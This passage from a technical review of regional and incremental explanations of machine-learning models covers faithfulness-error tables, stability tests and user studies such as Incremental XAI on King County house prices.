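Rules can follow the same pattern, with a default for typical cases and exceptions for the others. MUSE, with its default class, and VINE, with its curve for all cases, come close to this. A rule list makes the order explicit, and the reader applies the first rule that matches the case, or the default at the end if none does.

An exception in a rule list replaces the default answer, whereas an increment adjusts it. Replacement needs no arithmetic, but knowing the default doesn't help the reader with the exception. Bo and colleagues suggest keeping part of the rule and substituting one feature for another, so that someone who knows the default has only one new condition to learn. For example, a bank's model might approve most applicants if they have a high income and little debt, but approve self-employed applicants if they have a high income and a long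 trading history.

To find such pairs automatically, Bo and colleagues propose turning each region's rules into a decision tree and minimising the difference between the trees. One possible measure is the graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. They have not built this. They also outline a version for curves, with a base curve for each feature, an increment curve for atypical cases, and a penalty that keeps the curves smooth.

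Exceptions written as rules can overlap. For example, a large old house meets both an exception for large houses and one for old houses. Bo and colleagues suggest a tie-breaker or an order of priority, so that only one exception applies. Another option is to add both sets of increments. Two exceptions would then cover four kinds of house, but the estimates for large old houses would be accurate only if the two effects are additive.

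### Other changes between explanations

Adding an amount to each factor is only one way to relate two explanations. Wang and colleagues treat it as a special case of a general formula:

w_T = A w_O + b

Here w_O is the list of factors a person already knows, w_T is the list of factors for the new situation, A is a table of multipliers and b is a list of amounts to add. With four features, A and b contain 20 numbers, far more than the four factors in w_T. The formula is useful only if most of these numbers are fixed in advance, so Wang and colleagues use three restricted forms.

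| Change | What varies | A | b | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Region | Leaves factors unchanged | Increments | Increments other than 0 |
| Scaling | Prediction task | One multiplier per factor | 0 | Multipliers other than 1 |
| Mapping | Set of features | Conversion between features | 0 | Changes to shared features and links between different ones |

Translation is Incremental XAI. In each case, the method fits both explanations together and adds the penalty to their combined error.

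Scaling suits two related predictions about the same cases. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict diabetes and heart disease risk scores, using 3,310 records from a US health survey. Their interface shows how each diabetes factor changes for heart disease:

| Feature | Diabetes factor | Change | Heart disease factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.5 | 1.6 times bigger | 0.8 |
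| High blood pressure | 5.8 | Similar | 5.8 |
| Chest pain | 8.6 | 1.8 times bigger | 15 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.5 | Similar | 0.5 |
| Average blood sugar (%) | 15 | 5.1 times smaller, opposite | −3 |
| Relative has diabetes | 7.9 | 1.1 times smaller | 7 |
| Average risk score | 54 | 1.7 times smaller | 32 |

The last row replaces the constant. Wang and colleagues measure every feature from its average, so the explanation starts from the risk of an average person. The constant for the King County houses is the price of a new house with no rooms, no area and a grade of zero, so it doesn't describe an average house.

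One person in the data is 50 years old, 12 years below the average, which lowers the heart disease score by about 9.5 points. With the other features included, the estimate is 14, while the network predicts 11. This person's blood sugar is also below average, which raises the score by 4.4 points because the factor for blood sugar is negative. As with asthma and pneumonia, the factor describes the model and isn't evidence that high blood sugar protects the heart.

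The interface shows "5 times smaller" instead of a multiplier of 0.2. Wang and colleagues noticed that 0.2 looks closer to 1 than 5 does, although both represent a fivefold change. The penalty has the same asymmetry. It is 0.8 for a multiplier of 0.2 and 4 for a multiplier of 5, so the result can depend on which task people learn first.

Scaling avoids the problem with units, since the ratio of two area factors is the same in feet and metres. But it can't introduce a new effect. If a feature's factor is zero in the first task, it stays zero when multiplied by any number, whereas adding an increment could make it nonzero.

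Mapping is for explanations of the same prediction that use different features. A doctor might think in terms of BMI, while a patient thinks in terms of weight and height. In the example from Wang and colleagues, BMI relative to its average is roughly 0.3 times relative weight in kilograms minus 0.2 times relative height in centimetres. If each unit of BMI adds 0.5 to the risk score, then:

0.5 × BMI ≈ 0.5 × (0.3 × weight − 0.2 × height) = 0.15 × weight − 0.1 × height

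The new factors are therefore about 0.15 for weight and −0.1 for height, before any contribution from other features. The conversion is approximate because BMI is weight divided by the square of height. For a person who weighs 58 kg and is 158 cm tall, the rounded conversion puts BMI 6.1 below average, while the true difference is 6.9.

The derivation also assumes that the two explanations give the same estimate for every person. Wang and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each set of features, so the two models can give different estimates, and the mapping may partly reflect these differences. In the health example, a small part of the factor for high blood pressure carries over to other features, although blood pressure can't be calculated from them.

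A mapping can also be harder to learn than the explanation it produces. The mapping in the health example has eight non-zero entries, three of them equal to 1, while the new explanation has only five factors and an average. A mapping is most likely to help people who already know how the features are related, as many do for weight, height and BMI.

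## Checking what a split gains and where it fails

A split gives people more factors to learn, so it needs to make the explanation noticeably more faithful. Bo and colleagues measured the improvement on the King County houses, 1,025 heart disease records and 398 cars. They divided each data set's training data into five parts, fitted the explanations on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table shows the mean faithfulness error in each region.

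| Model's output | Region | Global | Separate regional | Incremental | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price ($ thousand) | Typical | 54.3 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 26.9 |
| | Atypical | 107.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 47.0 |
| Heart disease risk (percentage points) | Typical | 16.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| | Atypical | 20.0 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 9.4 |
| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Typical | 2.17 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 0.83 |
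| | Atypical | 1.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The split reduced the mean error in all six regions. Local explanations had the smallest errors, but Bo and colleagues tested each one only on the case it explains. These errors indicate how closely a linear explanation can match the forest for a single case, but not how well the same explanation would match it for other cases.

### Gains by region

Across all houses, separate regional explanations reduced the mean error by 29%, from $68,400 to $48,500. The reduction was 35% for typical houses and 20% for atypical ones. In dollars, the error fell by about the same amount in both groups, $19,200 for typical houses and $21,900 for atypical ones. The percentages here and the shares below are new calculations from the means that Bo and colleagues report.

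In the other data sets, by contrast, the error fell more for atypical cases than for typical ones. It fell by 21% for atypical patients and 9% for typical ones, and by 49% for atypical cars and 39% for typical ones. The improvement for typical patients was about as large as the variation between the five test parts, so it may be due to chance.

Expensive houses would have larger dollar errors even if the explanation suited them equally well. The forest's own error was $102,900 for typical houses and $213,200 for atypical ones. Dividing the faithfulness error by the forest's error adjusts for this, but only roughly, because the forest's error also depends on how predictable the prices are. The global explanation's error is 53% of the forest's for typical houses and 50% for atypical ones. With separate explanations, the figures are 34% and 40%. By this measure, the global explanation was about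 equally faithful in both regions, and the split helped typical houses more.

The means also reveal how many cases are in each region. If p is the share of atypical cases, then:

mean for all cases = (1 − p) × typical mean + p × atypical mean

For the global explanation of house prices, the share of atypical cases is p = (68.4 − 54.3) / (107.0 − 54.3), or about 27%. The same calculation gives about 40% for patients and 50% to 54% for cars, depending on which explanation's errors it uses. None of these groups is rare, and the "atypical" cars are at least as numerous as the "typical" ones. The global explanation was also less faithful for typical cars than for atypical ones, so an analyst who checked only the atypical cars would have missed the larger error.

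The split reduced the explanation's error for both typical and atypical houses. Typical houses account for about 71% of the total reduction because they are more common. Atypical houses' share of the remaining error rose from 42% to 47%, even though the split was meant to explain them better.

For houses, incremental explanations achieved 73% of the overall reduction in error that separate explanations did, and for patients and cars more than 90%. Sharing factors raised the error mainly for typical houses, where it was 18% higher than with separate explanations, compared with 3% higher for atypical houses. This is probably because the base factors have to suit the larger houses too.

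Comparing each region's explanation with the local explanations for that region suggests where another split might help. Regional explanations closed 70% of the gap between global and local error for typical houses, but only 37% for atypical ones. The houses above 2,500 square feet may therefore still include groups that need different factors.

### Moving the threshold

Bo and colleagues tried other thresholds, but the one the tree had selected gave the lowest overall error in all three data sets. The tree minimises squared error, while this test measured absolute error, so a few extreme cases probably didn't determine the thresholds on their own.

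The published curves are normalised to make their lowest points easier to see, so they show which threshold is best but not how much accuracy another threshold would lose. An analyst who wants to use a familiar cutoff, such as 3,000 square feet, needs the errors in dollars.

The errors for each region are harder to compare across thresholds, because the houses in each region change with the threshold. Raising the threshold removes the smallest houses from the upper region. The region's mean error can then rise even if the explanation is just as accurate for every remaining house. Comparing the errors of the same houses at each threshold avoids this problem.

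### Regional models as predictors

A more faithful explanation of the forest doesn't necessarily predict real outcomes better. Bo and colleagues also fitted the linear models to actual prices, diagnoses and fuel economy. The table shows the mean error for houses and cars, and the percentage of correct predictions for patients.

| | Region | Global | Separate regional | Incremental | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
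| Houses, error ($ thousand) | Typical | 113.5 | 105.5 | 108.5 | 102.9 |
| | Atypical | 231.2 | 227.0 | 225.1 | 213.2 |
| Patients, accuracy | Typical | 80% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| | Atypical | 56% | 62% | 60% | 85% |
| Cars, error (mpg) | Typical | 3.92 | 3.59 | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| | Atypical | 2.58 | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

For atypical houses, the split reduced the faithfulness error by $21,900 but reduced the error in predicting prices by only $4,200, less than half the standard deviation across test parts.

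For cars, two linear equations were almost as accurate as the forest, so an analyst could use them instead. This wouldn't work for heart disease, where the regional models were right for 71% of all patients and the forest for 85%. The heart disease models also pass the weighted sum of the factors through a curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%, so a reader can't get the risk just by adding them up.

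### Results for other methods

Other regional methods have also outperformed global or local alternatives, but the studies measure different things. In the depression data, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that BETA needed fewer regions than LIME and shorter rules than competing rule-based methods. It reached 85% agreement with the neural network at about 10 conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. This result comes from one data set. An agreement rate also needs a baseline, because if a network classed 80% of people as healthy, the rule "everyone is healthy" would match it 80% of the time.

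In their tests on artificial models, Amoukou and Brunel also tried a version of R-LOCO that defines regions with a tree. These regions are easier to describe to people than R-LOCO's default clusters, which don't come with a readable rule. This version identified 90% of the relevant features in the linear model, 73% in the curved model and 50% in the model with interactions. In the model with interactions, it did no better than a single global set of scores and worse than the default clusters.

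For GRANITE, Herbinger and colleagues measured disagreement between pairs of explanation methods on held-out data. With a gradient-boosted model of bike rentals, the disagreement between importance scores that include interactions and scores that leave them out fell to 42% of its original value after one level of splits and 6% after three. The disagreement between effects that account for correlations among features and effects that ignore them fell to 36% and then 11%. These percentages don't measure faithfulness error, because two methods can agree on a curved effect that a linear explanation would still describe badly.

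Artificial data make it easier to see when regions help. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests CALM, a model that can use a different curve for a feature in each region. In one test, the effect of one feature depended on the signs of two others. CALM achieved an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.48 for a model with a single curve per feature and 0.71 for a model with two-dimensional surfaces, which cannot represent an interaction among three features. In another test, the interaction was smooth and involved only two features. CALM approximated it with four regions and achieved 0.96, slightly below the 0.97 achieved with surfaces.

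### Held-out error with intervals

An audit of a regional explanation should start with the held-out error in each region and an interval around it. For n held-out cases whose errors have a standard deviation of s, an approximate 95% interval is:

mean error ± 1.96 × s / √n

A fifth of the King County data contains about 1,160 atypical houses. If the standard deviation of their errors equals the mean, the interval around the mean error of $85,100 is about $5,000 either way. A fifth of the car data contains only about 40 atypical cars. On the same assumption, the interval around their mean error of 0.87 miles per gallon runs from 0.60 to 1.14, which is too wide to detect a modest difference between two explanations.

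To compare two explanations, it is better to subtract their errors on each case and put the interval around the mean difference. Both explanations are tested on the same unusual cases, so much of the variation cancels out.

The standard deviation across five test parts can't replace this interval. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their cases, so the results are not independent. Bo and colleagues also report one threshold per data set. If the threshold is the same in all five rounds, the variation between them doesn't include uncertainty about where to split. Repeating the whole procedure on each resample, including the threshold search, would include that uncertainty.

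### Stability under resampling

A small change in the data can change a tree's first split, which may change every split below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distinguish two uses of a tree. A tree that replaces the complex model accurately describes how the predictions are made, even if its structure is partly due to chance. A tree meant to explain the complex model should stay the same when it is built from a different sample.

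Zhou and colleagues take advantage of the fact that an analyst can query the complex model for as many outputs as necessary. At each split, their method estimates the probability that a new sample would favour a different split. If the probability is too high, the method generates more cases. The number required is approximately:

new sample size = current sample size × (z for the target probability / z for the current probability)²

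Here z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to each probability. With 1,000 cases and a 20% chance of a different split, z is 0.84. Reducing that chance to 5% raises z to 1.64 and the required sample to about 3,800 cases. If two splits are almost equally good, the required sample can be very large, so the method stops at a set limit and uses the best split found so far. The formula is for classification trees, and a linear model tree would need its own version.

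The search procedure can also favour features with many possible thresholds. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for growing trees with a simple model in each region. One of them, SLIM, tries every feature and threshold, as the linear model tree for the houses does. Living area, with hundreds of possible thresholds, therefore has more chances to reduce the error by luck than grade, which has only a few. The other three algorithms reduce this bias by choosing the feature with a statistical test before looking for a threshold.

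Herbinger and colleagues measure stability by growing trees on slightly different training data and using each tree to divide the same evaluation cases. They compare the results with the Rand index:

Rand index = (pairs together in both partitions + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

In the ten-case example, the splits after case 7 and after case 8 differ only in where they put case 8. As a result, 9 of the 45 pairs are grouped differently, and the index is 36/45, or 0.8. A high value has to be compared with a baseline, because two unrelated splits that each put 27% of houses in the smaller region would still score about 0.52. With only two regions, the percentage of cases that change region is easier to interpret.

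The analyst should also record which features the splits use. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) reports this for large collections of trees trained on medical data. In the data on a heart valve procedure, 63% of the trees used the same feature for the first split. At the next level, the most common feature appeared in 44% of trees on one branch and 20% on the other. In the breast cancer data, the most common first feature appeared in only 39% of trees. Trees that split on different features can still produce nearly the same regions if those features are strongly correlated, so it helps to report the Rand index too.

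Splits made to explain a model can be more consistent. In one of REPID's tests on artificial data, Herbinger and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times for each of several models. The first split always used the same feature, at a threshold close to zero. Splits further down the tree varied more, particularly for a random forest and a support vector machine.

The largest of these stability tests covers the 376 features in CALM's 24 data sets. The table shows the percentage of features for which the results agreed across training runs on five overlapping parts of the data.

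| Result | All five agree | At least four agree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the feature gets separate curves | 77% | 90% |
| Which feature defines the first split | 74% | 87% |
| All the features used for splits | 71% | 81% |

Random resampling lowered these percentages by only one to three points. Some of the agreement is easy to achieve, because a feature that never gets separate curves counts as stable on all three measures. When a rule recurred, its threshold usually varied little, with a median spread of 0.08 of the feature's standard deviation.

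For incremental explanations, it also matters whether the same increments remain nonzero when the explanation is refit on a resample of the data. A measure in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) can be adapted to check this. It divides the number of features selected in both the original fit and a resample by the number selected in either, then averages over resamples. If the original explanation has increments for area and age, and a resample gives increments for area and grade, the score for that resample is 1/3. In that case, what a person learned from the original explanation about age mattering more in large houses depends on the sample.

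### Atypical cases left inside a region

A region can have a stable boundary and still contain cases that need different explanations. Running the group-by-group test on each region, as if it were a new data set, can reveal this. For the larger houses, the groups to test could include very old houses, houses with the highest grades and houses above 4,000 square feet.

If there are no obvious candidate groups, the gap between regional and local error can show where to look. A group with a large regional error but a small local one probably follows a simple pattern that the regional factors miss. If both errors are large, the model may be too irregular there for any linear explanation, and another split may not help.

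Zhou and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether to continue splitting when the model is a random forest. It checks whether the forest's predictions within a region differ by more than retraining on a different sample would change them. If they don't, further splits would describe chance patterns in the training data. In their experiments, forests generally had more structure than a single tree of ordinary depth could capture, so a region that looks uniform in a short explanation often isn't.

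Too few regions may do more harm than too many. Amoukou and Brunel varied the number of clusters in R-LOCO from 2 to 20. In the model with four true regions, R-LOCO identified 57% of the relevant features with two clusters and 64% with 20. In the linear model, which has two true regions, it identified between 96% and 98% throughout. Extra clusters did little harm as long as each contained enough cases, but each one adds another explanation for people to learn.

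### Features the explanation leaves out

An explanation can have low error in every region and still use different features from the model, as with the bail classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a rule set can match every prediction while omitting a feature the model relies on. Testing on more held-out data from the same source won't reveal the omission, because the missing feature and its substitute will still vary together.

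The analyst can test for this by changing only the omitted feature and querying the model again. If the output changes, the explanation is incomplete. The test is most important for features that would change people's opinion of the model, such as race in a bail decision. Some altered cases may be unrealistic, so it is best to start with changes that real cases show are possible.

### Inputs outside the data

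A rule such as "at least 2,500 square feet" also covers houses larger than any in the training data. For those houses, the incremental explanation still adds $215,000 for every extra thousand square feet, but a random forest's prediction stops changing with area because its trees have no thresholds in that range. The faithfulness error therefore keeps growing with the size of the house, and no test on held-out sales would reveal it.

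An explanation can be wrong for an unusual combination of values even when each value is within its normal range. In the study's tutorial, the lowest values are 1 bathroom, 960 square feet, a grade of 6 and an age of 1 year. For a house with all four, the incremental explanation gives a price of about $24,000. The forest averages prices from its training data, so it cannot predict less than $72,000, the lowest sale price in the records. The explanation is therefore at least $48,000 too low.

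An explanation should give the range of each feature in each region and warn about cases that have few similar ones in the data. Generated cases can help test the explanation where real cases are scarce, but the analyst should report their errors separately. Otherwise, the overall error would depend on how many cases the analyst generated. Generated cases can also be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues, for example, generate cases by smoothing the distribution of the real ones, which can create combinations of feature values that never occur.

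## Testing whether people can predict the model on atypical cases

Faithfulness error measures how closely an explanation matches the model for a reader who remembers every factor and makes no arithmetic mistakes. Real readers forget factors, round numbers and sometimes use the explanation for the wrong region. Forward simulation includes the effect of these errors because it compares people's estimates with the model's outputs.

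### Designing the test

A test of a regional explanation has six steps:

1. Teach each participant with one type of explanation, such as global or regional.
2. Check that participants can read it, and record how many fail in each group.
3. Hide the explanation and show only the feature values of new cases.
4. Use equal numbers of typical and atypical cases, in random order.
5. Ask participants to predict the model's output, and ask separately what they remember of the explanation.
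6. Give another group the same practice without any explanation.

Each participant should see only one type of explanation, because people tend to keep using the first account of a model they learn. The group without explanations shows how much people can learn just from seeing the model's outputs. Recording failures in step 2 matters because the formats differ in difficulty. If a harder format screens out more people, those who remain may be better at arithmetic than people in the other groups.

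The teaching cases should include atypical ones. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed showing people typical examples (prototypes) together with "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly.

Using equal numbers of typical and atypical cases in step 4 provides enough data on the atypical ones but gives them too much weight in the overall average. If people are off by $100,000 on typical houses and $250,000 on atypical ones, the average error over an equal mix is $175,000. In the King County data, where about 27% of houses are atypical, it would be about $140,000. It is therefore best to report the two groups separately.

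The test should also use cases where the two regional explanations disagree. For the 2,800-square-foot house in the tutorial, the increments lower the estimate by only about $23,000, so a person who forgot them would lose little accuracy. For a 5,000-square-foot house that is otherwise the same, the base factors give about $904,000, and the increments raise this to about $1,145,000.

Such cases can also reveal which explanation a person used. Wang and colleagues devised a score for people who learn explanations of two related prediction tasks, and it works equally well for two regions:

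score = log |answer − wrong explanation's estimate| − log |answer − right explanation's estimate|

A positive score means the answer is closer to the right explanation. For the 5,000-square-foot house, an answer of $1,050,000 is $146,000 from the typical estimate and $95,000 from the atypical one, so the score is positive.

More participants usually help more than extra cases per participant, because one person's errors tend to resemble each other. If r is the correlation between the errors of the same person, the answers carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

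effective number = (people × cases) / (1 + (cases − 1) × r)

With 40 people, 15 atypical cases each and a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same person, the 600 answers carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. Doubling the cases per person raises this only to 124, while doubling the people raises it to 231.

Finally, the analyst should keep several scores apart. The table shows the four that Bo and colleagues used.

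| Task | Explanation in view? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | No | Model's output |
| Predict the model with help | Yes | Model's output |
| Reproduce the explanation's estimate | No | Explanation's estimate |
| Recall the factors | No | Explanation's factors |

A person can do well on one task and badly on another. Someone who remembers every factor of an explanation will still predict the model badly if the explanation is unfaithful. After seeing enough of the model's outputs, a person may predict it fairly well even if they have forgotten the factors. Predicting with the explanation in view is the weakest evidence of learning, because a person can copy the explanation's estimate.

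### The Incremental XAI study

Bo and colleagues ran such a test on the King County houses, with participants from the study-recruitment website Prolific. Of those who attempted the screening questions, 160 passed and 336 failed. In one question, participants had to say which rule applied to houses of 1,800, 2,500 and 3,100 square feet, and to a house for which they knew only the grade. The study took a median of 96 minutes and paid £9, plus a bonus for accurate answers.

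Each participant learned from global, separate regional, incremental or local explanations. There was no group without explanations. Participants then estimated the forest's predictions for 30 houses, drawn at random from a pool of 50 typical and 50 atypical ones. Each house took three pages:

1. The participant saw only the feature values and estimated both the explanation's output and the forest's prediction. An on-screen calculator let them try out factors from memory.
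2. The participant saw the explanation, including its estimate, and predicted the forest's output again.
3. The participant saw the forest's actual prediction.

At the end, participants tried to recall the factors for houses in general, for typical houses and for atypical ones. The table shows the main results, as Bo and colleagues grouped them.

| Task | Groups compared | Mean error | Difference (95% interval) |
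|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the forest, explanation hidden | Global | $270,100 | |
| | All others | $172,600 | $97,300 ± $13,000 |
| Predict the forest, explanation in view | Global | $145,100 | |
| | All others | $66,000 | $79,100 ± $13,000 |
| Reproduce the explanation's estimate | Global and local | $231,600 | |
| | Separate and incremental | $134,200 | $97,500 ± $34,600 |

People who had studied the global explanation predicted the forest least accurately, even though they had the fewest numbers to learn. Bo and colleagues describe the difference of $97,300 as "16.5% lower error", but that is a percentage of the average house price, $589,800. Relative to the global group's error, the reduction is 36%. Similarly, the 13.4% they report for predictions made with the explanation in view is a 55% reduction relative to the global group's error.

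People predicted the model less accurately on atypical houses than on typical ones. On the atypical houses, those who had learned either kind of regional explanation were more accurate than those who had learned local ones. The size of this advantage is unclear because the paper's text gives $104,600 both as the regional groups' mean error and as the difference between the groups.

The $104,600 is more likely the difference between the groups' mean errors than the regional groups' own mean error. The text also gives the advantage as 17.7%, and $104,600 is 17.7% of the average price. Since the comparison mean is $292,800, the regional groups' mean error would then be about $188,200. A mean error of $104,600 would also be surprisingly low for the harder houses, given an average error of $172,600 for all houses. It is also unclear which group was used for comparison, because the sentence mentions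 only local explanations but the label on the $292,800 covers both global and local ones. Anyone citing either figure should check the published version first.

Much of the error came from people's memory and arithmetic. The predictions of people who had learned regional explanations differed from the explanation's estimate by an average of $134,200. Based on the cross-validation results, the estimates from these explanations would differ from the forest's predictions by only $60,000 to $65,000 on an equal mix of typical and atypical houses. An explanation that is easier to remember may therefore help people more than a slightly more faithful one.

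The results are harder to interpret when people could see the explanation. For the three more faithful types, people's average error was $66,000, close to what they would have got by copying the estimate on screen. For the global explanation, copying would have given an error of about $81,000 if the test houses resembled the validation data, but people were off by $145,100. They may have mistrusted the estimate and adjusted it in the wrong direction, or the global explanation may have fit the test houses poorly.

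Across all houses, people who had learned local explanations predicted the forest's outputs about as well as those who had learned regional ones. This is surprising, because the local group had never seen factors that applied to other houses. But they saw the forest's prediction after every house and may have learned from the prices alone. Global explanations could even have made people's predictions worse by teaching them one wrong set of factors. A group with no explanation would have helped to test both possibilities.

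### Incremental against separate explanations

People predicted the model with similar accuracy whether they saw incremental or separate regional explanations, both on atypical houses and overall. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equally good. Testing for equivalence would require deciding in advance how much extra error is acceptable.

Incremental explanations seem to have made people faster. When predicting the forest with the explanation hidden, people who had learned global or incremental explanations took 46.8 seconds on average, while those who had learned separate or local ones took 55.7 seconds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the slower time to the faster is 1.10 to 1.30. Because each group combines two types of explanation, this comparison doesn't show how much time incremental explanations save over separate ones.

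The evidence that incremental explanations are easier to remember is weaker. For most factors, recall did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was the constant, which people who had learned incremental explanations recalled more accurately than the global and local groups did, by $456,000 ± $185,000. This difference is large, since the constants were between about −$700,000 and −$1.7 million. But the incremental group did not recall the constant significantly better than people who had learned separate explanations, and that comparison matters most for the design.

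Participants did not notice these differences. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the explanations 0.84 for helpfulness on average, with no significant difference between types. They found it somewhat difficult to predict the forest without an explanation, rating its ease −0.75 on average.

In earlier interviews, 14 students had mixed views of the explanations. Some thought incremental explanations would be easier to remember because they had fewer numbers, but one found them more time-consuming because of the extra addition. Another believed they gave more accurate values, although they are slightly less faithful than separate explanations. Several students found the global explanation unrealistic because its factors never changed. One expected extra space to be worth less in a house that was already large, but the increments show the opposite. A participant with that expectation would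 have to unlearn it before the increments could help.

The study covers one prediction task, two regions and four features. People saw the forest's prediction after every house, which wouldn't happen if they had to rely on what they had learned. They learned and were tested in one session, so the results don't show what they would remember a week later. Bo and colleagues suggest that more practice could also improve learning from separate explanations, though perhaps not as much as it would improve learning from incremental ones. They don't expect incremental explanations to help domain experts much. They leave open whether people who predict a model better make better decisions.

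The equal mix of houses may also matter, because in ordinary use people would see larger houses about half as often as in the study and would get less practice with the increments. A follow-up could teach with a realistic mix and still test on an equal one.

### Reading an explanation without predicting the model

Some user studies ask people about the explanation instead of the model. Lakkaraju and Caruana tested BETA, which explains a classifier with two levels of rules, on the neural network that diagnosed depression. They showed each of 33 people a set of rules from BETA or one of two other methods, and asked five questions with the rules in view. In one question, people had to say whether they could be certain from the rules that a 65-year-old woman was healthy, and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people saw BETA's rules customised for each question.

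| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, customised for each question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

Decision lists may have taken longest because a reader has to check all the earlier rules before using a later one, while the rules in a decision set have no order.

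The differences in accuracy are small in absolute terms. If the first three groups each had 11 people, they gave about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers out of 55. The differences in time are larger, but the customised version had an advantage because the researchers had already selected the features each question was about.

These results show that people could find the right rule and read it correctly, but not that they could predict the network, because answers were marked correct if they matched the rules. BETA's rules matched the network in about 85% of cases, so a person who read them perfectly would be wrong about the network in the other 15%. If those cases were mostly atypical, people's scores on the questions would not have shown it.

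Predicting a model is also different from noticing when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the weights of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but seeing how a model worked made people less able to correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments. A study that aims to help people catch errors therefore needs to ask them to estimate the true value themselves, as well as predict the model's output.

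### How correct an explanation has to be

Regional explanations are more faithful than global ones, but this only helps if it lets people predict the model better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this link by controlling how correct the explanations were.

They created artificial curves in which a peak at a random position meant class A and a valley meant class B. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made the important one hard to find, so a heatmap highlighted its position. In four groups, the heatmap overlapped with the true position by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed in view throughout, so the test measured whether people could use the explanation without having to remember it. Guessing would give an accuracy of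 50%.

| Overlap | Mean accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% clearly lowered accuracy, but reducing it further to 55% made little difference. The effect of reducing it from 100% to 85% is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would matter. A comparison of incremental and separate explanations would also need a limit set in advance.

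Individual results varied in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which would happen only about 0.6% of the time by guessing. Many others stayed near chance. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classes, instead of making everyone slightly worse. A study of regional explanations should also report individual results, because a moderate average on atypical cases could mean that half of the participants learned the exception and half missed it.

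Only 12 of the 23 most accurate participants described the rule correctly. Nine described a different rule and two gave no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to put the rule into words. A test that relied only on descriptions would have failed them even though they could predict the classes, which supports scoring predictions separately from recall.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. With an overlap of 55%, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group predicted it barely better than chance. With full overlap, 59% agreed. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. The similar ratings for all types of explanation in the Incremental XAI study are therefore weak evidence that the types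 are equally useful.

These results can't be converted directly into dollars of faithfulness error. Within each group, every heatmap was wrong by about the same amount, whereas a global explanation can be right for most cases and badly wrong for a minority. People might learn to distrust an explanation that is always slightly off but keep trusting one that fails only on atypical cases. A study could test this by giving two groups explanations with the same average error, spread evenly across cases for one group and concentrated in a minority region for the other.

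### Rules, weights and memory

A regional explanation of house prices combines a rule, which identifies the region, with weights for the features. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how well people use each on its own. In 27,600 trials, 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. They used weights, a decision tree or a mixture of both, with and without the explanation in view.

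Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. People's predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, a problem they did not have with weights.

Interviews with 24 students suggest why. Students who used weights needed only a rough impression, such as which features counted strongly for or against a class. Students who used a tree had to remember the top feature, its threshold, which branch to follow and the next feature. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72, and a mistake like that can lead to the wrong half of the tree.

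Rawshan and colleagues turned these observations into a model of a user's memory. Each weight counts as one item to remember, so six features take six items. A tree needs an item for each threshold, the feature it applies to, both branches and the class at each ending. Even a tree with three thresholds and four endings takes 16 items. The single threshold of 2,500 square feet adds far fewer items, which is a reason to keep the rule for a region short.

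The memory model also suggests how incremental explanations could help. It gives every item an activation, and a person can recall the item only if its activation is high enough:

activation = ln(Σ 1/√(time since each use)) − mismatches + noise

Mismatches measure how much the item differs from what the person is trying to recall. A factor that someone used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.3, before accounting for mismatches and noise. If they used it four times around then, the activation is ln(0.4), or −0.9.

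With separate explanations, people use the factors for larger houses only when they see a larger house, which happens about eight times in a realistic sequence of 30 houses. With incremental explanations, they use the base factors all 30 times. If the uses are spread similarly over the session, this raises the activation by ln(30/8), or 1.3. The increments still get only eight uses, so they would be the easiest part to forget. Rawshan and colleagues didn't apply their model to regional explanations, so this is a prediction for future studies to test.

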